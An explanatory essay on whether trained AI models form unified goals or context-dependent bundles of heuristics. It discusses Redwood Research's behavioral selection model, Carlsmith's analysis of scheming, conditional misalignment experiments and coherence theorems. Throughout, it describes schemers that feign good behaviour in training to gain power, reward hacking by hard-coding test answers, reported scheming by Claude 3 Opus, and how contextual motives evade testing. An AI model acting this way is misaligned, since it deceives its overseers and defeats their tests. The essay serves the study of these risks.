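*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines which cognitive patterns cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen those patterns. A pattern can be anything from a long-term plan to a reflex for grabbing trash, so the model does not assume that an AI has a goal.

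In the model, a pattern's influence is how much it changes the probabilities of the AI's actions, and in how many contexts. An engineer could measure this by removing the pattern and seeing what changes. If the habit robot lost its tendency to go forward at blue walls, its probability of going forward in an empty blue corridor would drop from 95% to 50%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, would be 0.83 in that corridor and 0 in a white one, where the habit has no effect.

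Mallen and Shlegeris then draw a graph of causes and effects for an example coding agent. The agent's actions affect whether tests pass and what score it gets from a reward model, a network that rates its work. Together, these results determine its reward. The reward determines which patterns training strengthens, and so which ones have influence in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. That influence has further consequences, such as money or power for whatever the AI cares about.

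In this model, an agent with a given motivation favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. One can estimate how strongly training selects for the motivation by locating that result on the graph. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If the only way to raise the number is to pass more tests, training strengthens this motivation, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If the agent finds a way to edit the log file, it can raise the number without earning any reward, and training no longer favours the motivation.

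Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward in this example. Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment or for something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers aim for a consequence of influence, so they want influence as a means. The third kind, an "optimal kludge", combines motivations aimed at earlier causes of influence, such as passing tests.

Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of which passes only if the answer is wrong, and the reward model gives up to five points for a written report. An agent motivated only to write correct code will pass nine tests. If it also wants to satisfy tests that are wrong, it will pass all ten, and if it also wants to impress the reward model, it can reach the maximum of 15 points. A reward-seeker would get 15 too, but this kludge of motivations does so without representing reward. The motivations also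 need the right weights, since an agent that skipped two tests to spend longer on its report might score lower.

Kludges can include two kinds of motivation that are easy to confuse. A sparse motivation is always present, but the AI can act on it only in some situations. For example, an agent that always wants to satisfy wrong tests behaves normally when no tests are wrong. A context-dependent motivation is present only in some situations. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an experimental model from Anthropic that tries to exploit its grader when it writes code but behaves as intended in chat.

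Someone who loves swimming but lives far from water has a sparse motivation, while someone who enjoys it only on holiday has a context-dependent one. If a pool were built next door, the first person would swim more often, but the second would still enjoy swimming only on holiday. An agent with only sparse motivations has stable aims, even if there are many, and could trade them off against each other in a new situation. The argument about bundles fits an agent with context-dependent motivations much better, because no set of aims holds for it everywhere.

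### Whether "kludge" names a class

All optimal kludges have motivations that together earn maximum reward in training, so they form a class in the same sense as schemers and fitness-seekers. But knowing that a model is an optimal kludge helps very little in predicting what it will do next. A schemer will probably seek long-term power, whatever it ultimately wants, and a fitness-seeker will probably keep doing whatever gets reinforced. Mallen and Shlegeris say that a kludge's behaviour in deployment depends drastically on its particular motivations. Some kludges would lead an AI to take over the world if it got the chance, while others would not lead to particularly goal-directed behaviour at all. For prediction, then, "kludge" is a leftover category for policies that fit neither of the other two classes.

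The three categories also leave out models that earn less than the maximum reward, such as a kludge that misses a few points in every task. Such models may be the usual case. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even dangerously capable AIs to behave optimally, because training won't have optimized them hard enough and they may never try some of the behaviours that would earn more. The motivations developers intended could also survive training despite earning less than the maximum, perhaps alongside a small kludge of other motivations that earns the reward they miss. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls the three families "central but non-exhaustive", and its author does not expect real AIs to have clear-cut versions of the motivations it describes.

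Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of a motivation has the opposite problem, because it covers every possible policy. They acknowledge that any AI can be described as a collection of motivations, each aimed at the exact action the AI takes in one context. They consider this flexibility useful because they can describe a rule such as "close every bracket you open" and a plan for world domination in the same terms. But a description with a separate motivation for every situation only restates what the AI does. To predict behaviour in new situations, the description must have far fewer motivations than there are situations, and someone has to work out where each one applies.

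### Do goals explain behaviour or summarize it?

Whether a bundle of heuristics has no aim depends partly on what counts as an aim. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, an originator of shard theory, discuss this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). The essay responds to the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because many more goals would motivate scheming than would motivate honest good performance.

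Belrose and Pope object that similar counting would predict that neural networks never generalize. For a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, vastly more functions get all 992 right and nearly everything else wrong than add correctly, yet such networks do learn to solve new problems. A defender of the counting argument could reply that one should count only fundamental things, and that goals are more fundamental than behaviour because they explain it. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They favour goal reductionism, on which an AI learns many contextual heuristics, and saying that it has a goal is just a way of categorizing the resulting behaviour.

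They argue partly that a goal slot is inefficient, because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to the goals it actually pursues and could not take shortcuts that work for only one task. They also argue that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system considered enough plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

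The hospital example shows that an internal score is not enough to make a system pursue what the score is supposed to measure. But the result depends on a classifier that has learned only what safe plans tend to look like. A system that predicted the consequences of each plan might well come up with blackmail. The planning robot's internal goal does explain its behaviour, because an engineer who replaces the goal can predict where the robot will go.

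Belrose and Pope's other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, both aims catch equally many flies, so natural selection cannot favour either. Fodor considered this a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that the frog has one precise inner goal. Evolution, like AI training, only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

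This answer works for a frog that stays in its pond. But AI developers often use a system in situations that differ from its training, which is like moving the frog to a place full of drifting soot. Whether the frog will snap at the soot is a factual question even if its inner goal has no precise content. Belrose and Pope agree that reductionism leaves important questions open, including which learned patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations. Researchers meant to use classes of motives to answer those questions.

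Carlsmith replied that explicit goals help explain what people do. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will get him there. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if an AI's goals were only a convenient summary of its behavior. But AIs that reason strategically about explicit goals, as people do, would have goals in a stronger sense. Another critic pointed out that the term "nuclear explosion" describes something real, even though an explosion is only a large number of atoms splitting and there is no minimum number that makes it an explosion. Belrose and Pope's side later said they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

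A goal realist would say that a bundle of heuristics with nothing like a goal inside it cannot be a reward-seeker, however it behaves. A reductionist would call it a reward-seeker if it reliably behaved like one in new situations as well as old ones. The third premise of the argument is therefore safest when stated as a claim about behaviour, namely that a bundle has no aim if no short description of an aim predicts what it does in new situations.

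### Labelling one coding assistant

A hypothetical coding assistant was rewarded in its last stage of training for passing tests in software projects, and some of those tests were wrong. It learned to look for a genuine fix first, but to hard-code the expected answer (write it directly into the code) if the same test failed three times. It also kept a habit from an earlier stage of training of pointing out mistakes to users in chat.

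Each class would explain the assistant's behaviour differently. A training saint would want tests to pass because the developers rewarded that. A misgeneralized model might want tests to pass only in software projects. A reward-seeker would want the reward itself, and a schemer would want high scores to gain power later. The table compares their likely behaviour with what the assistant does.

| Situation | Assistant | Saint | Misgeneralized model | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
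|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project contains a wrong test, as in training | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| The same, but developers credibly say that only reporting the wrong test will earn reward | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Reports the test | Reports the test |
| The test expects a new random number each time, so hard-coding cannot work | Hard-codes anyway | Tries something else | Tries something else | Tries something else | Tries something else |
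| A user pastes the code and the wrong test into a chat | Reports the test | Hard-codes | No clear prediction | Depends on what it thinks earns reward | Depends on what it thinks will help it gain power |

All four labels correctly predict the model's behavior in the situation from training. The developers' announcement counts against the reward-seeker and the schemer, since both would have used the information. The random number counts against every label, because a model that wanted anything from a passing test would notice that hard-coding no longer helps. The random number is a version of the devaluation test used on rats, except that it makes the action useless instead of making the outcome less valuable.

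A wrong label could lead developers to try the wrong remedy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to redirect a fitness-seeker with very little training, or even by describing the new reward in its instructions, because it already tries to do whatever is rewarded. If developers mistook this assistant for a reward-seeker, they might tell it that hard-coding is no longer rewarded and expect it to stop, but it would continue until they trained the habit away.

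### Ways to keep the labels

One could give the assistant a different label in each context, such as "training saint in software projects, honest adviser in chat". This works well if the contexts are few and clearly separated, as they may be for Anthropic's experimental model. It corrects the table's prediction about chat, but it still wrongly predicts that the assistant will respond to the random number by trying something else. It also gives no prediction for a new context, or for one that combines two old ones, such as a chat window from which the assistant can edit a whole project. Predicting behavior there depends more on where the boundary between contexts lies than on the labels, and nobody can find that boundary by asking what the assistant wants. Splitting the contexts further whenever a prediction fails leads back to one label per situation.

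Another approach is to treat the model as having a mixture of motives. Carlsmith thinks mixed motives are fairly plausible, and compares them to those of an employee who wants good performance reviews both for their own sake and to avoid being fired. He hopes his analysis of each pure class will apply to the matching part of a mixed model. In its latest work, Redwood Research attributes much of the risk from fitness-seeking to AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign.

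A mixture differs from a bundle in how it responds when the stakes change. Suppose an assistant gives some weight to passing tests and some to being honest, in every context. If its code will control a medical device, so that a hidden error could kill someone, honesty should count for more in its software projects as well as in chat. The assistant in the table would not become more honest in software projects, because its habit of pointing out mistakes is not active there. If a tester ran both contexts many times and found it "60% honest", that number would depend on which situations the tester included, like the maze network's 71% preference for cheese, and would change if the tester added more chats.

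Describing a model as a mixture therefore works well if it has sparse motivations, but poorly if it has context-dependent habits. For mixed models, Carlsmith advises asking whether the model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the way that schemers are. For example, developers can check whether it hides its motives when they honestly offer it a reason to reveal them, and whether it deliberately underperforms. These questions concern what the model does, so developers can also ask them about a bundle of heuristics.

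This suggests classifying models by their predicted behaviour rather than their motives. Redwood Research already does something like this for simple habits. It excludes hard-coding the answers to wrong tests from fitness-seeking and calls it reward hacking, a name for the behaviour. In the same article, Redwood Research suggests that models with such habits are less dangerous than fitness-seekers, because they are less ambitious and are coherent only in the circumstances they usually work in. The most accurate description of the assistant in the table is also a description of behaviour, "hard-codes after three failures in a software project".

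But developers have to find these descriptions by testing, and each one covers only situations like those they tested. The descriptions also leave out why the behaviour occurs, which can matter for how to change it. Redwood Research describes current AIs' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It gives several reasons why an AI might do careless work when the results are hard to check. The AI may only be trying to do well in ways that someone might check. It may be trying to do good work but lack useful heuristics, because training gave it little feedback on such tasks. Or it may not be trying very hard. Telling the AI that experts will check its work more thoroughly could help in the first case, but in the second it would still not know how to do better.

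## Whether a bundle of heuristics could scheme

Safety researchers tend to fear schemers more than models with other kinds of motives, because a schemer would behave well in training and testing to gain power later. A policy with no unified goal might seem incapable of such a plan. Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards (situational awareness). It must care about consequences after the incentivized episode ends. It must also conclude that performing well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to bring those consequences about.

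A bundle of heuristics can have situational awareness, because this is a kind of knowledge and doesn't depend on the model's aims. A model that learns to predict text also learns a lot about how developers train AI. Carlsmith is less sure that the model will connect these facts to itself. It may say that it is GPT-4 because training rewarded that answer, without using the fact anywhere else. But if the model makes the connection, a heuristic can respond to "this is a training run" just as the habit robot responds to a blue wall.

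Having goals about the distant future is harder. The habit robot doesn't represent outcomes, so it can't have such goals. A heuristic that plans can, and Carlsmith points out that goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose developers give a model five minutes for each mathematics problem. It may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal need not end after five minutes. Training would penalize the goal only if it lowered the model's score, for example by leading the model to spend its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century.

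### Good behaviour that depends on a calculation

The last requirement, a conclusion about power, is the hardest for a bundle of heuristics to meet. Carlsmith argues that scheming may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. His example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which adapts to many situations in ways that reliably lead to winning, though it is brittle in others. Nobody thinks AlphaStar is a schemer. To be one, it would have to play well because it had worked out that winning would bring it power after training, and it can win without any such reasoning.

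The same may be true of an AI assistant. Answering requests takes some flexible planning, but the assistant may earn much of its reward through local habits and tastes. To be a pure schemer, it would have to be helpful only because it calculates that this leads to power, and be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Suppose it became convinced that no AI would ever gain anything from its good behaviour. A pure schemer would then have no reason to keep helping, but an assistant made of helpful habits would carry on, like a rat that keeps pressing the lever for pellets it no longer wants.

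Carlsmith doesn't press this argument far, because he already assumes a fairly high standard of goal-directedness for all his classes. The argument's strength also depends on the training tasks. Winning at StarCraft requires no thought about institutions, people or the coming year. But a model trained to run a business for months has to plan far ahead, and scheming may require little more than that.

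### Working for an ulterior motive

A messy schemer may perform worse on the training tasks than a model motivated to do them for their own sake, just as Bob would probably do worse than Fred on the factory farm. It would then earn less reward, and training would tend to select against it.

Bob's job is an extreme case because it directly offends his values. Carlsmith also considers a milder one, in which two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years. One does it for money that he will eventually spend on making paperclips, and the other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves it to do better work, because he will have developed an eye for bricks and many small preferences about how to lay them. But Carlsmith puts little weight on the argument, since plenty of people do excellent work for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies who do well in governments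 they despise.

Scheming also takes effort. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to game its training takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. Watching for a chance to escape human control would take more computation, and so would any sabotage along the way. A 0.1% difference matters only if training optimizes the model hard enough to be sensitive to it, and Carlsmith thinks such differences could easily be outweighed by others, such as how early the developers stop training.

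A schemer could also reduce these disadvantages by relying on habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that it could do nearly all of its work with the same fast, specialized heuristics that a kludge uses. It would then need to reason about power only often enough to know when to override them, so a model made up mostly of heuristics could still be a schemer.

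### Whether gaming the training protects a goal

In the usual account, an AI schemes to protect its goal. If it openly pursued a goal that training does not reward, training would change that goal, so it performs well to avoid this. Carlsmith calls the strictest version of this idea the crystallization hypothesis, which holds that a model's goals stop changing once it starts gaming its training. The reasoning is that the model's goal already directs it towards high reward, so training can improve the score only by making the model better at pursuing that goal.

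This reasoning works best if the goal and the machinery are separate. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric trillionaire who offers a long-lived altruist billions of dollars to spend on good causes in return for stacking bricks in the desert for a million years. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts his brain, making what he just did more likely whenever he stacks better than expected and less likely whenever he stacks worse. Reinforcement learning uses the advantage in the same way.

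Carlsmith doubts the crystallization hypothesis, which says that the altruist can keep his values by stacking bricks as well as he can. After a million years, the man might well love the intricacies of good brickwork and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick. The patterns of attention that make him good at stacking are tied to what he cares about, so the machine can't easily improve one without changing the other. Similarly, an animal rights activist who spent decades attached to this machine on a factory farm would probably become less sensitive to the animals around her.

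Even a cleanly separate goal might not stay fixed. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that many different goals would lead a schemer to behave identically in training. If a model performs well so that it can make paperclips later, an update that changed its goal to making staples would not reduce its reward. Nothing in training holds the goal at paperclips, so it could "float around" among the goals that motivate scheming. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

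Scheming doesn't require protecting one's goals perfectly, however. The activist might come out more callous, and even enjoy the job somewhat, yet still donate her wages as planned. An altruist trapped in the desert might also stack bricks because an escape attempt would fail and lead the machine to change him even more. But if he came out caring only about bricks, the plan would have defeated itself, and he would be no threat to the trillionaire.

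A motive within a bundle can guard itself against training only in situations where it is active, because elsewhere it has no influence on what the model does. Training in those other situations can still alter it, since heuristics in a real network share weights. In the gated-vote model, however, a heuristic gets no update while its gate is closed, so a motive that is active only in rare situations could go through a lot of training almost unchanged without guarding itself.

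### One far-reaching motive

Messy minds can seek power, and Carlsmith gives people as an example. A politician may rely on gut instinct in debates and still spend twenty years working towards high office. Her ambition can drive that effort without explaining everything she does, as long as she can use her general ability to plan in pursuit of it and it overrides her other impulses at important moments.

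A model could develop a motive to scheme gradually. In one of Carlsmith's scenarios, long-term curiosity appears as one drive among many. It starts to make the model reason a little about how to do well in training so that it can learn more later. That reasoning earns some reward, so each update slightly increases its influence over the model's behaviour.

This story avoids a problem with the idea that training could turn an ordinary model into a schemer from scratch. Each gradient update is tiny and changes the model in whatever way improves the score immediately. Carlsmith compares the task to adjusting a man's brain so that he stops mainly wanting to spend time with his family and devotes himself to the far future. No small change to his synapses would do this, and half of the change might bring no benefit. In a messy model, Carlsmith adds, training would have to redirect many heuristics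 that concern the current episode and build new machinery for reasoning about power. Redirecting the heuristics to something nearby that earns more reward would probably be easier. But he doesn't rule out the harder route, because networks have so many weights that training often finds unexpected paths.

The far-reaching goal might also come from outside the model. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) tested language models as agents in 400 scenarios, each with an ordinary task that the agent could complete without scheming. Some versions also gave the agent a long-term goal, such as preserving itself. Adding such a goal increased scheming more than anything else the study varied, including how closely the agent was watched. The study probably overestimated the effect, because it kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed after receiving such a goal and a light hint.

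Ruan and colleagues count any covert pursuit of a misaligned goal as scheming, even if the model is not gaming its training. In this broader sense, a bundle of heuristics could scheme during a single conversation if it had a general habit of pursuing whatever goal its instructions contain and could plan well enough to see that concealment would help. The scheme would not carry over to the next conversation, with different instructions.

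### Scheming and cheating that depend on context

Some evidence suggests that real models scheme for different things in different situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemed, but did so for the sake of animal welfare in certain situations that concerned animals and to protect its long-run harmlessness in certain others. If the context determined which value the model had, its scheming did not serve a single long-term goal.

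The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Claude cared about both values throughout and acted to protect whichever one each situation threatened. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need situations where the topic relates to one value but only the other is threatened, such as a conversation about farm animals in which only harmlessness is at stake. A model that cares about both values throughout should still protect harmlessness there.

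The other finding comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in work from November 2025 studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more widely. They then gave the models safety training. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misaligned behaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but in some cases as much as 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent.

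The behavioral selection model illustrates context-dependent motivation with a coding-and-chat model. A schemer behaves well in a test because it has worked out that it should, whereas this model may have learned to behave well only in chat. A developer who tested only chat could not tell the two apart.

Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern deliberately. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with helpful chat. Even when insecure code was 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. This rose to 25% when the researchers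 asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data.

They also corrected an earlier result, in which training on insecure code that users had openly requested seemed to cause no wider misbehaviour. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, like the notes in its training data. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Giving an innocent reason for the code had therefore confined the problem in GPT-4.1 to certain contexts without removing it.

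In terms of the gated-vote model, the gate in these networks opened for a narrow range of prompts but changed their behavior on many subjects. When a prompt resembled the training data, they gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to recipes or code. Some contexts can therefore activate what looks like a different character, rather than a small, local habit like skipping a test.

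It is also hard to predict which prompts will trigger a conditional behavior. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer as Hitler when the prompt told them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained models also answered as Hitler at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some copies answered as Hitler up to 90% of the time and others never did, although their training differed only by chance.

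A heuristic can also activate in too many contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned responses suitable for one context and then gave them in similar contexts where they were harmful. Before this training, the network represented the two kinds of request very similarly, so training on one changed its response to the other. None of the training data was bad, so developers could not have prevented the problem by removing bad examples.

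Most of this evidence comes from small experiments in which models were trained to imitate sample answers. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup a toy and did not test full reinforcement learning. Further training also reduced the problem a lot. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to code-like prompts only 0.41% of the time, which was still about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts.

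### What a clean test can tell developers

If a model's motives depend on context, its good behaviour in one context is weak evidence about another. A simple calculation shows how much testing can miss. Suppose a harmful motive is active in a fraction q of the situations a model meets. The probability that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the motive is active in one of every 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it. It would be active about 100 times over a million uses.

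Developers can do better than random testing if they know which cues to try, but Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know which training data were harmful is unlikely to guess them, and there may be too many possible cues to test them all. They suggest making tests as varied as possible, or using tools that search for unintended behaviour by examining how the training data are organized. The experiments with fish and code were easy to interpret because the researchers had planted the connection between cue and behaviour themselves.

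A unified schemer makes clean tests uninformative for a different reason. It tries to pass them so that developers will deploy it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore predicts that schemers will fail inspections less often than kludges do, although a schemer may misjudge what developers can see. A contextual motive without such a plan doesn't lead the model to avoid detection, so if testers recreate the situation that triggers it, the bad behaviour will appear at its usual rate, even if the model could tell that it was a test.

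Developers would learn more from catching a unified schemer once than from catching a bundle of heuristics misbehaving once. If a model deceives them in one context to gain long-term power, they have reason to distrust everything it does. When they find that a bundle of heuristics misbehaves while writing Python, they learn about its behaviour in coding and perhaps in similar tasks. Training away that behaviour may leave another one, triggered in a different context, unchanged.

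### How dangerous contextual scheming would be

A model that schemes only in some contexts would find it hard to carry out a long plan. Carlsmith observes that deception takes more effort than honesty, because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an innocent person can just remember what happened. Sabotage takes even more effort, because the damage has to be hidden too, whereas a spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act exactly as a loyal employee would. A unified schemer could keep up this effort across tasks, but a contextual schemer that hid a flaw while writing a program might later review the program in a context where the motive was inactive, and report the flaw.

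For this reason, a takeover that required months of coordinated deception would be much more likely to come from a unified schemer. Contextual motives are more worrying when a single context provides enough access to do serious harm. Anthropic's models kept their misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks, where an AI can run programs and change files, but lost it in chat. Copies of a contextual schemer could also act together. A company may run thousands of copies of one model on the same kind of task, and a motive activated by that task would be active in all of them at once.

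## Whether consistency or reflection forces a single goal

A model that hides a flaw in one context and reports it in another is working against itself. Many writers on AI safety expect capable agents to remove such conflicts and so end up with one consistent goal, even if training first gave them a bundle of heuristics. Some argue that inconsistent agents waste resources. Others point to long tasks, which seem to require pursuing an outcome steadily, or to reflection, since an agent that thinks about its own motives may try to reconcile them.

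### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. A trader offers to swap it for C at a price of $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has what it started with but is $3 poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

A strategy is "dominated" if some other strategy would have been better in one respect that the agent cares about and no worse in any other. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes how AI safety researchers argue from this idea. They say that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. They add that sufficiently advanced AIs won't choose dominated strategies, and conclude that these AIs will be expected-utility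 maximizers. Many writers then infer that such AIs will appear goal-directed, seek power and resist being shut down.

The mathematics behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. If a lottery gives outcome x_i with probability p_i, and u assigns a number to each outcome, the lottery's expected utility is Σ p_i u(x_i). The theorem has four axioms:

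- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

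If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If it violates any of them, no such u exists. The agent in the money pump violates transitivity, and no u can fit its preferences because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes an agent ranks highly. In a world without chance, the independence and continuity axioms impose almost no constraints, and the theorem implies little more than that the agent can rank outcomes. This alone doesn't show that the agent will seek power. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes a related objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so maximizing one doesn't make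 a system goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts that the objection is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Such a force plausibly exists for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If the agent in the money pump wants money and notices that it has paid 3 for nothing, it has a reason to change its preferences. But when the habit robot wastes its battery on trips down the blue corridor, nothing in it counts that as a loss. An argument from consistency therefore also needs the premise that the agent cares about what its actions lead to, and someone who expects a bundle of heuristics would dispute that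 premise.

### Gaps in a ranking

Thornley's own objection is that no theorem supports the first step of the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

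The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent has to choose something, because there are two ways to have no preference between two options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first once it contains eleven. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

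A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose a woman has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't consider worse than the album. She has lost a dollar. But her preferences didn't force her to make both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She won't accept the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album.

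This rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as she knows which trades are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires her to take C. That would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and she would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

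Thinking ahead can help her make gains as well as avoid losses. If she starts with the egg alone, she may be able to trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. If she refuses every trade that isn't an immediate improvement, she will miss the dollar.

Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AIs to have complete preferences, and therefore little reason to expect them to maximize expected utility. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that there is a good case for revising decision theory to accommodate them.

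This helps a planner with several values more than it helps a bundle of simple heuristics, because Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down and compare it with what is now on offer. In the gated-vote model, a heuristic responds only to the current situation, so a simple bundle could lose the dollar repeatedly. However, if the agent kept a record of the options it refused, one more heuristic could check the record and vote against anything worse than those options. This would make the agent harder to exploit without giving it a single goal.

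### When preferences change with the context

In the original money pump, the agent holds three conflicting preferences at once, and they form a cycle. The preferences in a bundle of heuristics are more likely to conflict between situations, and such conflicts need not form a cycle. Someone who pays for coffee every morning and herbal tea every night is not being money-pumped, because coffee in the morning and coffee at night are different options.

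One could excuse any behaviour this way by describing outcomes finely enough, which is the trivial utility function again. But some conflicts between contexts do waste resources. Suppose a robot spends half its time in a blue corridor, where its goal is to keep a certain door open all day, and half in a white one, where its goal is to keep the same door shut all day. It moves between the corridors 20 times a day and uses one unit of energy each time to open or shut the door. If it changed the door only once a day, at noon, the door would still be open half the time, and the robot would save 19 units a day.

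This is a dominated strategy if the robot cares about energy in both corridors. It arises because the two motives affect the same lasting state of the door, and acting on one reverses the effect of acting on the other. A coding assistant that skips difficult tests in software projects and admits mistakes in chat may never face such a conflict, since the two habits rarely affect the same thing. Even the robot won't necessarily adopt the better schedule, because one of its motives would have to depend on predictions about what will happen when it is in the other corridor.

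### Long tasks

Developers want to give AIs longer and longer tasks, and this may push a bundle of heuristics towards a single goal more strongly than any trader exploiting its inconsistent preferences would. Nate Soares has argued that success at long-horizon tasks goes with wanting things in a behavioural sense, which means that the system keeps steering towards an outcome when something gets in the way, whatever is happening inside it.

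Suppose an AI has to get a factory built. Suppliers may go bankrupt, inspectors may reject the drawings, and the ground may flood. If there are 20 such obstacles and each can take three forms, the AI could meet about 3.5 billion different combinations, too many to learn one by one. But if the right response to each obstacle doesn't depend on the others, 60 heuristics can handle every combination. The variety of situations therefore doesn't rule out a policy made of heuristics. Such a policy has difficulty when responses do depend on each other, for example if the AI should delay the concrete only when the crane is also late, or when the AI meets an obstacle unlike any in training. The AI then has to work out which actions still lead to a finished factory. Local rules might do this, as the kernels in the Sokoban network do for pushing boxes, but the network as a whole would then be planning.

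The argument is about persistence during a task, which is different from having one goal across all tasks. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this distinction in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). In an example the essay takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a good chess move can win a game, which wins a tournament, whose prize money pays for a rental car, which someone drives to the supermarket to get milk. Reasoning like this across different subjects is a large part of general intelligence. But nostalgebraist points out that people can do it without a fixed goal directing all their planning, and that they use the same ability for many largely unrelated purposes.

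In a reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, TekhneMakre argued that an agent still needs some unity to have a large effect on the world. Its actions must add up to that effect, so its behaviour is closer to optimizing a utility function than if they cancelled out. This is right about the actions that produced the effect, but it doesn't establish what the agent does the rest of the time or whether its next large effect will be related to the last one.

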